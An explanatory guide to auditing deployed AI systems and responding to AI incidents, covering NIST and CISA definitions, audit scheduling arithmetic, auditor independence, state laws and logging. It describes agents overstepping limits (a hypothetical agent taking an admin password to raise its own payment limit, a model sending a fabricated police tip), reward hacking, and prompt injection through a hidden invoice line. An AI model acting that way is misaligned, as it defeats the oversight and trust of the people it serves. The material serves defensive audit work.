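# Auditing deployed AI systems and responding to incidents with security teams

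## What a production audit is and what counts as an AI incident

A production audit is a planned examination of an AI system in live use. The auditors state their criteria beforehand, check the running system against them, record their findings and follow up on them. An AI incident is an event in which someone attacks or misuses an AI system, or the system malfunctions, causing harm or an imminent risk of harm. Audits and incidents overlap in practice. An auditor who discovers that a customer-service assistant sends one customer's records to another has found an incident to hand to a security team. The people who investigate it will depend on system records that an earlier audit should have confirmed were being kept.

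### The system is more than its model

The model is the trained network that turns input into output. It cannot pay a bill or open a file on its own. An organisation puts a deployed AI system into production, which consists of the model and its instructions, data sources, tools, permissions and filters.

Suppose a company uses an agent (an AI system that takes actions through tools, accounts or other software) to pay its suppliers. An outside firm, the provider, supplies the model. The company, the deployer, writes the agent's standing instructions, connects it to the invoice inbox and a database of approved suppliers, gives it a payment tool, sets limits on the account it pays from, and adds a filter that holds back odd-looking payments. If an engineer raises the limit on that account, the system can do more damage even though the model has not changed.

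Three US agencies draw a similar boundary: NIST (the National Institute of Standards and Technology), CISA (the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency) and the NSA (the National Security Agency). Their *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) defines an agent as at least one generative model plus the software that equips it with tools, and an agent may contain several sub-agents. Saul (2026), who heads the customer incident response team at Amazon Web Services, is more practical, telling organisations to catalogue the execution roles, access keys, service accounts and delegation tokens that a system uses. He also tells them to map its data flows end to end, including the sources it retrieves documents from. An inventory that lists only a model's name and version omits most of this information.

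### Audits, monitoring and testing

Monitoring is the ongoing measurement of a deployed system, done mostly by software, and it usually produces alerts. An audit is a periodic review by people that produces findings somebody has to act on. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (NIST SP 800-61r3; Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025) separates the two activities for computer security in general. It recommends monitoring networks, hardware, software, staff activity and outside providers "at all times". It separately recommends evaluating the incident response programme itself periodically, through self-assessment, third-party assessment or independent audit.

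An audit can therefore have monitoring as its object. Six months without an alert may mean a healthy system or a broken sensor, and the dashboard looks the same either way. The agencies' practices of October 2026 include this use of auditors: as The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports, they advise organisations to have independent outsiders assess their control, monitoring and detection protocols. (NIST has a separate report, AI 800-4, on why deployed AI systems are hard to monitor.)

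In pre-release evaluation, testers run the model or the finished product against prepared tasks, in a configuration they choose, before users reach it. They cannot test the supplier database as it will be in month eight of deployment, or the extra permission someone will grant for a one-off job and forget to withdraw.

Red-teaming is testing by simulated attack. In-Q-Tel (2026), a non-profit investor that serves the US intelligence agencies, describes it as a "time-bound evaluation" of an AI system's risks. It can happen before or after release, and auditors may order it as one of their tests. A red team looks for ways to break into the system. Even if it finds none, an audit would still need to check criteria such as whether a member of staff reviews the agent's larger payments. In-Q-Tel combines the two terms as "audit/red-team" in its slides, so a buyer who orders an "audit" may want to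 ask which one the supplier means.

### The security operations centre and the response cycle

A security operations centre (SOC) is the team that monitors an organisation's systems for security events. Some organisations staff their own, and others pay a contractor. Logs from computers, networks and user accounts flow to a small number of central servers. Software correlates the entries and filters them to a number that people can review, and analysts separate the false alarms and harmless anomalies from the events that need a response.

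Nelson and colleagues distinguish between events, adverse events and cybersecurity incidents. An event is any observable occurrence that involves computing assets, such as a login attempt. An adverse event is one with a negative consequence, whatever the cause, including a power failure. A cybersecurity incident is a narrower category. It is an occurrence that, without lawful authority, actually or imminently jeopardises the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information or an information system, or that violates or imminently threatens to violate the law, security policies or acceptable-use policies. If an adverse event meets criteria that the organisation wrote in advance, analysts declare an incident and the response plan starts.

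The edition of April 2025 replaced an older picture of that plan. The 2012 edition had a loop of four phases: preparation; detection and analysis; containment, eradication and recovery; and post-incident activity. A separate team could run that loop now and then, because incidents were fairly rare and response usually took no more than a day or two. Recovery today often takes weeks or months, according to Nelson and colleagues, and so they spread the work over the six functions of NIST's general Cybersecurity Framework:

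- **Govern**: leaders set policy and settle who has authority to do what, including who may shut a system down.
- **Identify**: the organisation works out what it owns and what could go wrong with it.
- **Protect**: staff put safeguards in place, among them backups and logs.
- **Detect**: analysts find possible attacks, study them and declare incidents.
- **Respond**: handlers rank the incident, investigate it, limit the damage and tell those who need to know.
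- **Recover**: staff restore the affected systems and operations.

Govern, Identify and Protect continue whether or not anything is wrong. Detect, Respond and Recover make up the incident response itself. People apply lessons from each of the six to the others as soon as they learn them, instead of waiting for a closing meeting. In the company with the paying agent, finance and security would agree beforehand who may switch the agent off. An alert on a payment to an unfamiliar account would reach the SOC, and a handler would suspend the agent's account and ask the bank to recall the money. The company would restart the agent only after someone had dealt with the cause.

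All of this guidance is for cybersecurity incidents. Nelson and colleagues list AI, along with privacy and safety, among the other risks that should inform decisions during an incident. But their definition of an incident is a poor fit for a case where an agent misreads one digit and pays a stranger, with no intruder involved.

### Three kinds of AI incident

NIST began to fill this gap at a workshop on 14 May 2026, where *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026) proposed two working categories.

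In an "AI cybersecurity incident," an AI system is the target of an attack. The working definition comes from a playbook by the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, a partnership that CISA leads. It resembles the definition in SP 800-61r3 and also covers any other system that the AI system enables or creates. Examples include theft of a model, poisoning of its data, compromise of its suppliers, and prompt injection, in which an attacker places text in a system's input that makes the model follow the attacker's instructions. If a fraudster hides a line in an invoice that tells the AI agent paying it to use a different bank account, and the agent complies, the company has had an AI cybersecurity incident.

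In an "AI-induced incident", the AI is the source of the harm, and nobody has compromised its security. The cause may be misuse or malfunction. As an example of misuse, Raunak and Cihon mention a state that runs hacking operations through many accounts at an AI provider. Their examples of malfunction are invented facts, flattery that encourages a user's delusions, and reward hacking, where a system satisfies the measure of success without doing the task. It would be misuse if an employee had the agent pay a supplier he made up, and malfunction if the agent misread a digit.

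These draft definitions treat near misses inconsistently. An attack counts once the danger is imminent, but an AI-induced incident requires harm that has already happened. Taken literally, a misdirected payment that the bank stops in time is an incident if a fraudster arranged it but not if the agent misread the invoice. A response team has good reason to count both, since the agent's error will recur and the bank may be slower next time. Nelson (2026), in *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents*, raised another difficulty. AI can be the victim in an incident, but it can also be a deceiver (it writes a better phishing email) or a force-multiplier (it runs an attacker's whole campaign). A company whose staff fall for a machine-written email has a phishing incident, but its own AI systems may have had no part in it. Nelson left open what guidance should cover cases where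 only the attacker uses AI.

The term "control incident" dates from October 2026. NIST, NSA and CISA define an "SI control incident" as an occurrence in which one or more AI agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the policies, controls or security measures the operator uses to limit the task or ensure human oversight. Those limits may be explicit or implicit. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", which US federal documents have used instead of "AI" since an executive order of 29 September that year. The order covers the same technologies as the existing statutory definition of AI, as MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’* explains. The agencies also define a near-miss as an event that stopped short of an incident but presented a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. They wrote the document, which includes ten practices for preparation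 and response, mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, but add that it may apply to deployers.

If the paying agent could not get approval for a large invoice, found an administrator's password in a shared folder and raised its own limit without being told to, that would be a control incident. It would count even if the agent hacked no outside system. National Law Review lists unauthorised financial transactions, unauthorised messages to outsiders and unauthorised use of physical machinery among the agencies' examples. In a real case, Anthropic has said that one of its models sent a fabricated tip to the Philadelphia police, according to TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion piece by a co-founder of the security vendor Mitiga.

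The hidden line in the invoice falls outside this definition because the agencies use "uninstructed" for an action that neither the operator nor any adversarial source directed. A fraudster who injects a prompt is an adversarial source, so the payment counts as instructed. The same applies when someone has planted a backdoor in the model. Responders need this distinction because an injection means they have an attacker to look for and a route to close, whereas a control incident may have no attacker, so they examine the agent's training, its instructions and the gaps in its controls.

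The TechRadar columnist considers the exclusion a blind spot. He counts roughly 30 cases of unauthorised agent actions that four AI companies disclosed between July and October 2026, about half of which reached an outside party, and he complains that the agencies wrote for the laboratories rather than the victims. He has a commercial interest here, but his point about audience is fair, because a company that loses money to an agent loses the same amount whether or not someone hijacked the agent first. His complaint is weaker against the definition itself, since NIST's working categories still count prompt injection as an AI cybersecurity incident. A more serious problem is that responders seldom know at the outset which kind of incident they have. A misdirected payment on a bank statement could result from a hidden instruction, an employee's fraud, a misread digit or a stolen password.

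### Where ordinary incident response comes under strain

NIST's report on the May workshop, which drew more than 400 participants, says that response cycles built for conventional software "may fracture or be incomplete" when responders apply them to AI (quoted in MeriTalk). Saul takes a milder view in his workshop abstract (NIST, 2026), calling the established cycle proven but arguing that each phase needs rethinking when the asset under attack is a model or an agent. He is describing the four-phase cycle from 2012, which practitioners evidently still use. Both views are the opinions of experienced people, not findings from a measured comparison. NIST plans to update SP 800-61, with one part on attacks and possibly another on misuse and malfunction, but has set no deadline. Four properties of AI systems account for much of the concern.

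**Outputs vary for the same input.** A language model computes probabilities for the next fragment of text, and the software around it usually draws one fragment at random according to those probabilities. The same invoice can therefore produce a correct payment on Monday and a wrong one on Tuesday. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that workshop participants saw this as an obstacle to forensic work, because investigators may fail to reproduce the incident. If a fault appears with probability *p* on each independent run, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* runs is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a fault that appears once in a hundred runs, a single replay has a 1% chance of showing it, a hundred replays have a 63% chance, and it takes about 300 to reach 95%. One clean replay is therefore very weak evidence that nothing happened or that a repair has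 worked.

**A system's behaviour can change even when nobody has changed its code.** The provider may update the model without changing its name, someone may edit a document the system retrieves, or customers may start asking different questions. Practitioners call it drift when a system's inputs or behaviour move away from those of a reference period. SP 800-61r3 recommends monitoring software and hardware configurations for deviations from a security baseline, but that check can find no deviations while the system's answers get worse. Saul asks teams to write down in advance what drift looks like in their system and where a compromise could hide behind "normal" behaviour. Without such a description, the SOC has nothing to compare current behaviour with.

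**Many faults have no patch.** A conventional vulnerability is usually in identifiable lines of code. The vendor corrects them, and a scanner can confirm which machines have the correction. A model's tendency to follow instructions in an invoice comes from a very large number of numerical weights set by training, and no one can identify a faulty one. Further training or firmer instructions may make the fault rarer without removing it. Faults in other parts of the system, such as an overly wide permission or a bug in the payment tool, can be repaired in the ordinary way. When a fault can't be repaired, the team has to limit what it can lead to, for instance by removing the tool or requiring a person's approval. Isolating a single computer may not stop an agent that works through several connected services, according to ExecutiveGov's account of the workshop, where participants asked for more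 attention to withdrawing credentials.

**The evidence is in the prompts and tool calls.** Conventional monitoring of networks, computers and identities may miss a prompt injection. In the invoice fraud, the agent logs in with its own valid account and uses the payment tool in the normal way. The text that entered the model and the sequence of calls that followed reveal the fraud. If the company kept neither, it may never learn which kind of incident it had. According to MeriTalk, workshop participants described a tension between preserving prompts, outputs and tool-use records for investigators and protecting the sensitive information in them. When a vendor hosts the agent, the vendor holds the record of the agent's steps, and the deployer has only the logs of the systems on which the agent acted.

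## Deciding what to audit, how often and who does it

Planning starts with an inventory of the AI systems in use. Each entry covers the whole deployed system, not only its model, and names its vendors and an owner. The owner needs the authority to change the system or switch it off. If auditors send their findings to a shared mailbox rather than to a named owner, a fault may continue while people work out who is responsible for fixing it.

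An insurer might run a claims assistant that handles 200,000 conversations a month. Customers ask it how a claim is progressing or why a payment was smaller than they expected. The assistant can open customer files and issue small refunds, and an outside provider supplies the model. The inventory entry would list the exact model version, the current text of the assistant's instructions, the databases it searches, the permissions on the account that opens the files, the refund limit, and the manager in the claims department who is responsible for the assistant.

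Some AI use never reaches the inventory. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026, NIST AI 800-4) reports practitioners' complaints that organisations often do not know which AI services their staff use, especially through personal accounts and on personal devices. Practitioners were also unsure what to do about ordinary commercial software that now has AI features, and when such a feature is too minor to monitor. A note-taking feature in the insurer's video-call software belongs in the inventory if claims staff discuss customers' injuries on those calls.

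The insurer can't examine everything equally closely, so it ranks its systems by the harm they could do. The harm depends on how many people a fault would affect, how badly it would hurt them, whether the damage is reversible, and whether a person checks the output before it takes effect. A tool that drafts job advertisements ranks low because a recruiter reads every draft. A model that flags claims as possibly fraudulent handles far fewer cases than the claims assistant, but one wrong flag can delay the money a family needs to repair its roof.

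The claims assistant ranks high because it handles many conversations and nobody reviews its answers before customers see them. At that volume, a fault that showed another customer's file in one conversation out of 10,000 would do so about 20 times a month. Showing a medical report to a stranger also can't be undone, whereas the insurer can reclaim a mistaken refund. Two systems that run on the same model may sit at opposite ends of this ranking, because it depends on what each system can read and do.

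### Setting the scope

Rao and colleagues sort the monitoring of live AI systems into six categories, which also work as a checklist of what an audit could cover.

| Category | What it measures | A question for the claims assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Whether the system still works as intended | Does it quote the right policy terms and refund the right amount? |
| Operational | Whether the service stays consistent across its infrastructure | Does it keep answering after a storm, when claims surge? |
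| Human factors | The quality and transparency of people's dealings with the system | Can a distressed customer tell that it is software, and reach a person? |
| Security | Where the system is open to attack or misuse | Can text in an uploaded document make it open another customer's file? |
| Compliance | Whether the system follows laws, standards and internal rules | Does it use customers' medical details only as the law allows? |
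| Large-scale impacts | Wide downstream effects on people | Do some groups of customers get refunds less often than others with similar claims? |

Rao and colleagues developed the categories from published papers and workshops. They began with 23 papers and drafted a first set of categories, partly from suggestions by three language models that they had given the papers' abstracts. They then held three online workshops in April and May 2025, one with 33 people from federal agencies, one with 26 outside specialists, and one with 157 attendees from NIST's AI Consortium. (They report over 250 attendees in total, but these figures add up to 216.) The reading list grew to 87 papers, and two reviewers sorted the workshop remarks by theme. Nobody recorded the sessions, so the quotations come from notes.

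The exercise shows what practitioners worry about, but Rao and colleagues did not measure whether organisations that cover all six categories have fewer incidents. They also acknowledge that the categories overlap. Workshop participants talked proportionally more about human factors, while the papers focused more on security. Both gave less attention to operations and compliance. An insurer that set its audit scope by what people write about most could easily fail to check whether its assistant obeys insurance law.

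A single audit needn't cover all six. Given its ranking, the insurer might audit security and functionality several times a year and the other four annually. The scope of each audit should be explicit. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, a proposal for outside audits of the companies that build the most capable models, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) ask auditors to list whatever they excluded and explain why, for example because they lacked money or were refused access.

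They also describe how an audit can be right about what it examined and wrong about the risk. They call this an abstraction error, and give four forms of it. All four carry over to the insurer:

- **Portfolio blindness.** The auditors examine the best-behaved system. They pass the public claims assistant and never look at the version for staff, which has wider permissions.
- **Configuration drift.** The auditors test a staging copy, or the settings as they stood in March. Meanwhile someone has loosened a filter or connected a new database to the live system.
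- **Safe parts in an unsafe assembly.** The model refuses to reveal personal data when the auditors ask it directly, and the refund tool respects its limit. Together they may still issue fifty refunds to one caller who asks fifty times.
- **Boundary mismatch.** The chat window has strong defences, but the store where the insurer keeps the conversation logs does not.

Brundage and colleagues conclude that auditors should audit the whole company. That makes sense for a laboratory with dozens of unreleased models. For an insurer it would be expensive, and auditors could probably get most of the benefit by auditing the complete live system, with its actual permissions, and checking that the tested configuration is the one customers use.

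### Calendar, triggers and continuous checks

Nobody has established how often deployed AI systems should be audited. Participants in NIST's workshops asked how often to do it, whether time or events should set the schedule, and whether "continuous" really means continuous. Rao and colleagues record these as open questions. *Securing the AI Lifecycle*, a guide from the American research organisation RAND, calls for "regular" auditing and security assessment of live models but gives no interval. It does recommend that organisations document and review every change to training data, model code and configuration.

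Brundage and colleagues propose matching how often something is reviewed to how quickly it changes. Governance, safety culture and incident response procedures change slowly, so an annual or half-yearly review is enough. A new release or a serious incident should prompt its own review. They want continuous automated monitoring for what changes fastest, such as live behaviour, configuration and how people use the system. No one has tested this proposal against alternatives, but its reasoning holds up well when applied to the claims assistant.

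The main advantage of auditing on a fixed schedule is that audits happen even when nobody suspects a problem. This matters because drift can begin without anyone at the insurer changing anything. The disadvantage is that a fault introduced the day after an audit won't be caught by an audit until the next one.

Triggered audits deal with that wait. The insurer runs one when it changes the model, the instructions, a tool or a permission, ideally before the change reaches customers. But this works only if somebody knows about the change and reports it. If even correcting a spelling mistake in the instructions requires a full audit, staff will soon stop reporting their edits.

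Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that the field has no agreed threshold for a material change. The insurer could reasonably require a review before any change that widens what the assistant can read or do, such as a higher refund limit, access to a second customer database or a new model version. A change of wording could go through with a short standard test.

Continuous checks are quick and cheap to repeat. Software can count refunds per hour and raise an alert when the number doubles. But it detects only what someone has set it to measure, and a small, steady number of wrong refunds since launch would look normal.

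Brundage and colleagues add a safeguard that would suit all three schedules. An audit conclusion should state the conditions it depends on, such as the model version, the safety settings and how users reach the system, and should lapse when one of them changes. The insurer could then write "passed in June, for this version and a refund limit of this amount" in its inventory, so that anyone who raises the limit can see that the pass no longer applies.

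### How long a fault goes unnoticed

We can work out the effect of the audit interval under simple assumptions. Suppose the insurer audits every *T* days, and each audit has a chance *p* of finding a given fault, regardless of what earlier audits found. The fault begins at a random moment between two audits and lasts until an audit finds it.

The wait from the start of the fault to the next audit is anywhere from 0 to *T* days, so it averages *T*/2. If that audit misses the fault, the insurer waits another *T* days for the next, and so on. The number of audits needed follows a geometric distribution, which has a mean of 1/*p*. (With *p* = 0.5, it takes two audits on average.) The first audit comes after *T*/2 days and each of the others adds *T*, which gives:

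mean delay = *T*/2 + (1/*p* − 1)*T* = *T*(1/*p* − 1/2)

A thorough quarterly audit with *T* = 90 and *p* = 0.6 has a mean delay of 90 × (1.667 − 0.5) = 105 days. A quick weekly audit with *T* = 7 and *p* = 0.3 has a mean delay of 7 × (3.333 − 0.5), or about 20 days. The weekly audit is half as likely to catch the fault each time, but on average it finds the fault about five times sooner. The assistant holds roughly 6,700 conversations a day, so a fault that exposes a file once in 10,000 conversations would do so about 70 times before the quarterly audit found it and about 13 times before the weekly audit did.

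Better quarterly audits can't close this gap. Even a perfect one, with *p* = 1, would take 45 days on average to find a fault, because faults can arise at any time between audits. A weekly audit matches that average with a *p* of only 0.14. But the insurer would run about 13 weekly audits for every quarterly one, so each would have to cost less than a thirteenth as much for the weekly schedule to be cheaper, which in practice means automating most of the audit.

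Triggers also shorten the delay. If the insurer audits immediately after the change that introduced the fault and then returns to its 90-day cycle, there is no initial wait, and the mean delay falls from 105 days to *T*(1/*p* − 1), or 60 days.

These are averages, and some faults last much longer. With *p* = 0.6, a fault has a 16% chance of escaping two quarterly audits in a row. By the third audit, it will have lasted between 180 and 270 days. The formula also accounts only for the audits. A customer who complains on the third day reveals the fault sooner than either schedule would, and auditors who take three weeks to write up a finding add three weeks to the delay.

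The most doubtful assumption is that each audit has a fresh chance of finding every remaining fault. Suppose the weekly audit finds 30% of faults on its first attempt. It might have a 30% chance of finding each fault every week, in which case hardly any would survive a year of audits. Or it might find 30% of faults easily and be unable to find the other 70%, perhaps because all its test conversations are in English and those faults appear only in Spanish. The first week's results would look the same in both cases. If the audit can't find the other 70%, the second insurer would still have those faults after a year, and their mean delay would be infinite.

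Most real audits probably fall in between, where the formula underestimates the delay. If half the faults have a *p* of 0.55 and the other half 0.05, the average is still 0.3, but the mean delay for weekly audits is 73 days rather than 20, because the hard faults take so long to find.

Running the same audit more often does little to reveal faults that every run misses. The insurer has to vary the audit by using different test data, another method or other people. It can also plant harmless faults and check whether the second audit finds any that the first missed. If it finds none, the second audit is repeating the first. Participants in NIST's workshops named the "streetlight effect", the habit of searching where data is easy to get, as a hazard here. Brundage and colleagues similarly note that auditors can easily end up examining what is easiest to understand instead of what is most risky.

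### Who carries out the audit

The team that runs the claims assistant has the best access and can audit it at the lowest cost. Its members can read the instructions, logs and permission settings, and they can start immediately. But they also chose those settings, so they are likely to test for the failures they had in mind when they built the system, and a bad finding reflects on their own work.

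A separate in-house team, such as an internal audit department that reports to the board, can see nearly as much but has less at stake in the result. Clause 9.2 of ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI within an organisation, requires an arrangement of this kind. The organisation must carry out internal audits at planned intervals, which it sets itself, and choose objective and impartial auditors. These audits cover the management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and procedures around AI, so an insurer could satisfy the clause and still have an AI assistant that quotes the wrong policy terms.

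Whether in-house auditors are independent enough depends on who has to believe them. One participant in NIST's workshops asked how anyone could trust internal compliance monitoring after so many compliance failures. Brundage and colleagues hold that an internal audit department can't give outsiders credible assurance on its own, however separate it is from the product teams. Their argument is sound when the audit is meant to persuade customers and regulators. If the aim is only to find faults, an in-house auditor with full access to the logs may well do better than an outsider who has only a login and three weeks to work.

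Brundage is a former policy researcher at OpenAI. According to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026), he launched the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) in January 2026 to press for external audits of leading AI models. He and his co-authors grade such audits by how much they can establish:

- **Level 1** takes a few weeks to a few months. Auditors query the system from outside, see a limited amount of internal information and largely take the company's word for the rest. The rough cost is $300,000 to $600,000.
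- **Level 2** takes months. Auditors interview staff, read decision records, repeat some of the company's own tests and confirm that the model they examined is the one in use. It might cost $1 million or more.
- **Levels 3 and 4** involve continuous access over years, and at the top level auditors could detect deliberate deception. Each could cost several million dollars a year. Brundage and colleagues consider level 3 very difficult at present and level 4 infeasible.

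They attach "very high uncertainty" to these prices, which are for audits of frontier developers. An audit of one claims assistant should cost much less, though they give no figure. Several co-authors work for organisations that evaluate or certify AI, including METR, Apollo Research and UL Solutions, and such organisations would get more work if companies adopted the proposal.

The levels are still useful to a buyer because they tie confidence in an audit to the auditors' access. A level 1 audit can't detect a gap between what a company's documents describe and what its staff do. An insurer that pays for an external audit but supplies only a test account and a policy manual gets a level 1 audit, whatever the certificate is called. Auditors also need freedom to choose their own measures and to widen the scope when they find something unexpected. Outside auditors can see only as much of the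 model as the provider allows, so the insurer should negotiate access in its contract with the provider before needing it.

Outsiders have a financial problem of their own, since the company they examine usually pays them. Brundage and colleagues say payment must never depend on the result. They don't think this is enough, because an auditor who hopes for next year's contract still has a reason to be kind. Their further safeguards include public disclosure of financial ties, a waiting period for people who move between auditors and the companies they audit, and a ban on lead auditors holding shares in the company. They would prefer payment arrangements that break the direct link altogether. (Field experiments in other industries have tested what happens when the audited company no longer picks and pays its auditor; they come up later, with the other studies.)

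In other fields, a client that provides more than 10% or 15% of an audit firm's fees counts as a threat to the firm's independence. Auditors of frontier laboratories may struggle to keep each client below that share, because there are so few laboratories. An insurer's share should be easier to keep low, because an insurer is one of many possible clients.

For the claims assistant, the product team could sensibly run the weekly checks, including a review of sampled conversations, while in-house auditors do the quarterly audit and the reviews before major changes. An external auditor could come once a year and spend part of the time checking whether the internal audits find anything. The insurer also has to decide who acts on the results. Participants in NIST's workshops asked who is responsible for fixing the problems found through monitoring, and Rao and colleagues leave the question open.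 A single company can make the owner named in its inventory responsible.

### Audit duties in law and in voluntary commitments

As of October 2026, none of the recent American measures on AI auditing requires the insurer to audit its claims assistant. They mostly concern companies that develop models, and the strictest has not yet taken effect. Insurance rules, data-protection rules or the insurer's contracts may still require audits. If the insurer claims to conform to ISO/IEC 42001, a voluntary standard, it has committed to the internal audits in clause 9.2.

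The governor of Illinois signed the General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (Senate Bill 315) in early July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) notes that California and New York already had safety and disclosure laws for large AI developers, but that Illinois is the first state to require an independent audit every year. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audit duty starts a year later (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026).

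The duty applies to "large frontier developers", companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, had revenues above $500 million in the previous year. From 1 January 2028, or 90 days after it first qualifies if that is later, such a company must hire a third party every year to audit its compliance with the Act's section on safety frameworks. A safety framework is the company's published account of how it assesses and limits catastrophic risks.

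The auditor must have demonstrated competence and access to technical expertise in the safety of frontier models. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and payment may not depend on the findings. The developer must give the auditor unredacted access to all materials the auditor reasonably needs, but may restrict note-taking and require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises. The auditor's report covers any material deviations, the developer's internal controls, the methods used and any conflicts of interest, and the lead auditor signs it. The developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving the report.

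These terms meet several of Brundage's conditions but don't address his main worry, because the developer still chooses and pays the auditor. The developer also has considerable influence over the criteria, since the audit largely tests whether the company followed its own framework. Annual audits are also slow. By the formula above, even a faultless one would find a breach an average of about six months after the breach began, though the Act sets separate and much shorter deadlines for reporting serious incidents. An insurer does benefit, because it will be able to read the published audit before it chooses a provider.

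In September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills that set standards for AI auditors but don't require companies to be audited. Senate Bill 813 takes effect on 1 January. According to the California State Senate, it creates a voluntary framework under which "independent verification organizations" assess AI systems and models, and it sets requirements for their expertise. Assembly Bill 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for independence, transparency and integrity, CIO Dive reports.

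Accounts of what the verification organisations will check differ somewhat. CIO Dive describes assessments of compliance with state law. An analysis for the California State Assembly, written before the bill's final passage, calls the organisations "effectively super-auditors" that could judge whether a system goes beyond the legal minimum. Readers will therefore learn little from a certificate under the scheme unless they know which standard the organisation applied. The analysis lists Fathom, where one of Brundage's co-authors works, as the bill's sponsor. It also lists AI safety groups as supporters and technology trade associations as opponents.

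The remaining commitments are promises. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a White House accord that covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, the Associated Press reported that month in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. Earlier in September, Anthropic committed to embedding outside evaluators in the company, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match it, according to the news agency ANI. Embedded evaluators could notice a change within days, which an annual auditor cannot do. Their usefulness depends on what the company lets them see and whether they may publish findings it dislikes.

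## Keeping the records that audits and investigations need

An auditor who arrives in June can watch the claims assistant at work, but to learn what it did in March, she needs the records the insurer made at the time. Investigators need such records too, because replaying a conversation can produce a different reply. For that reason, *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025), from the Coalition for Secure AI, a project of the standards body OASIS, calls it essential to preserve the model's raw output.

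### What to record

Each kind of record answers a different question about what the system did.

| Record | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Input and output | What did the customer type or upload, and what did the assistant reply? |
| Model version and settings | Which model wrote the reply? |
| System-prompt version | Which standing instructions from the insurer applied at the time? |
| Retrieved documents | What did the software look up and add to the model's input? |
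| Tool calls and results | What did the assistant try to do, and what came back? |
| Identity and permissions | For whom did it act, through which account, and what could that account do? |
| Filter decisions | Which checks ran, and what did they stop or let through? |
| Configuration changes | Who changed the system, when, and with whose approval? |

Every entry also needs a time and an identifier that links it to the others. The coalition adds measures such as response times and the volume of text processed. These help analysts spot abuse, such as someone sending thousands of queries to copy the model, but they help little in reconstructing a single refund. The change log should cover repairs as well as planned releases. *Exploring the AI Incident Documentation Practice* (Turri, 2026) lists data updates, retraining and the response to an earlier incident among the points where problems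 can arise.

Some log entries don't identify exactly what the system used. A model's name may not be enough, because the provider can update the model without changing the name. OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI*, a set of standard field names for logging AI systems, therefore has one field for the model requested (its example is "gpt-4") and another for the model that answered ("gpt-4-0613"). If the insurer logs only the first, it can't tell when the model changed. Similarly, the standard calls for at least an identifier and a relevance score for each retrieved document, but if someone has edited the document since, the identifier leads to the new text. The insurer should keep a copy of the text retrieved, or number the document's versions and keep them all.

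Default settings can also leave gaps. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* makes recording the model's output and the system instructions opt-in. Logging software that follows these defaults could collect months of timings without recording anything the assistant said. Logging software may also truncate long messages, which could remove an attacker's instruction from the record if it was on the last page of an uploaded document.

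### One refund, recorded in full

Here is an invented record of a refund by the claims assistant.

| Item | Recorded value |
|---|---|
| Time | 14 September 2026, 14:42:07.318 UTC |
| Identifiers | Conversation C-58213; provider's response P-7f3a; tool calls T-1 and T-2 |
| Customer | Policyholder 20417, logged in with a password and a texted code |
| Account and permissions | "claims-assistant-live"; may read the logged-in customer's file and refund up to $50 |
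| Model | Requested "model-a"; "model-a-2026-08-12" answered; randomness setting 0.2 |
| System prompt | Version 41 |
| Input | "You charged my $45 inspection fee twice", with receipt.pdf (copy in the evidence store) |
| Retrieved document | Fee policy, version 12, paragraph 3 |
| Tool call T-1 | Look up payments by policyholder 20417. Result: $45 on 1 September, $45 on 3 September |
| Filter decisions | Attachment scan, version 7: no hidden instructions found. Refund check: $45 is within the limit |
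| Tool call T-2 | Refund the $45 payment of 3 September. Result: accepted at 14:42:11.904, refund F-30977 |
| Output | "I have refunded the second $45 payment." |
| Configuration | Release 88. On 2 September the claims manager raised the refund limit from $25 to $50; the head of security approved |

An auditor can confirm from this that the customer paid twice and that the assistant refunded the right payment. The configuration entry is easy to leave out. Suppose the insurer lowers the limit back to $25 in October. Without that entry, an auditor in November would see a $45 refund next to a $25 limit and wrongly report that the control had failed.

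OpenTelemetry has standard names for most of these items, but its generative AI set has none for the account's permissions, the filters' decisions or the approval of a change, so the insurer has to add those fields itself. TinyFish's *The OTel GenAI spec has an implicit reader*, a vendor's newsletter, attributes the omissions to a focus on developers. A developer tracing a failed task needs to know which software ran, while an auditor also wants to know who authorised it to act and within what limits.

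### What ordinary security logs leave out

The insurer's existing security logs would hold very little of this. Its network log would show only an encrypted connection to the provider and the amount of data sent. As in the invoice fraud described earlier, a refund caused by a hidden instruction in receipt.pdf would look the same as a legitimate one.

Six cybersecurity agencies from five countries describe a more serious, hypothetical version in the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026). A company gives a purchasing agent broad access to its financial systems. An attacker takes over one of the agent's minor tools and uses it to change contracts and approve payments. The audit logs look legitimate because a trusted agent carried out every step, which delays detection.

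Participants at NIST's May 2026 workshop on AI incidents made "reasoning-layer telemetry" (records of activity inside the AI system) a technical priority, ExecutiveGov reports. These records should include the tool calls themselves. The explanations a model writes for its actions are also worth keeping, but they are themselves model output and may be wrong about what it did.

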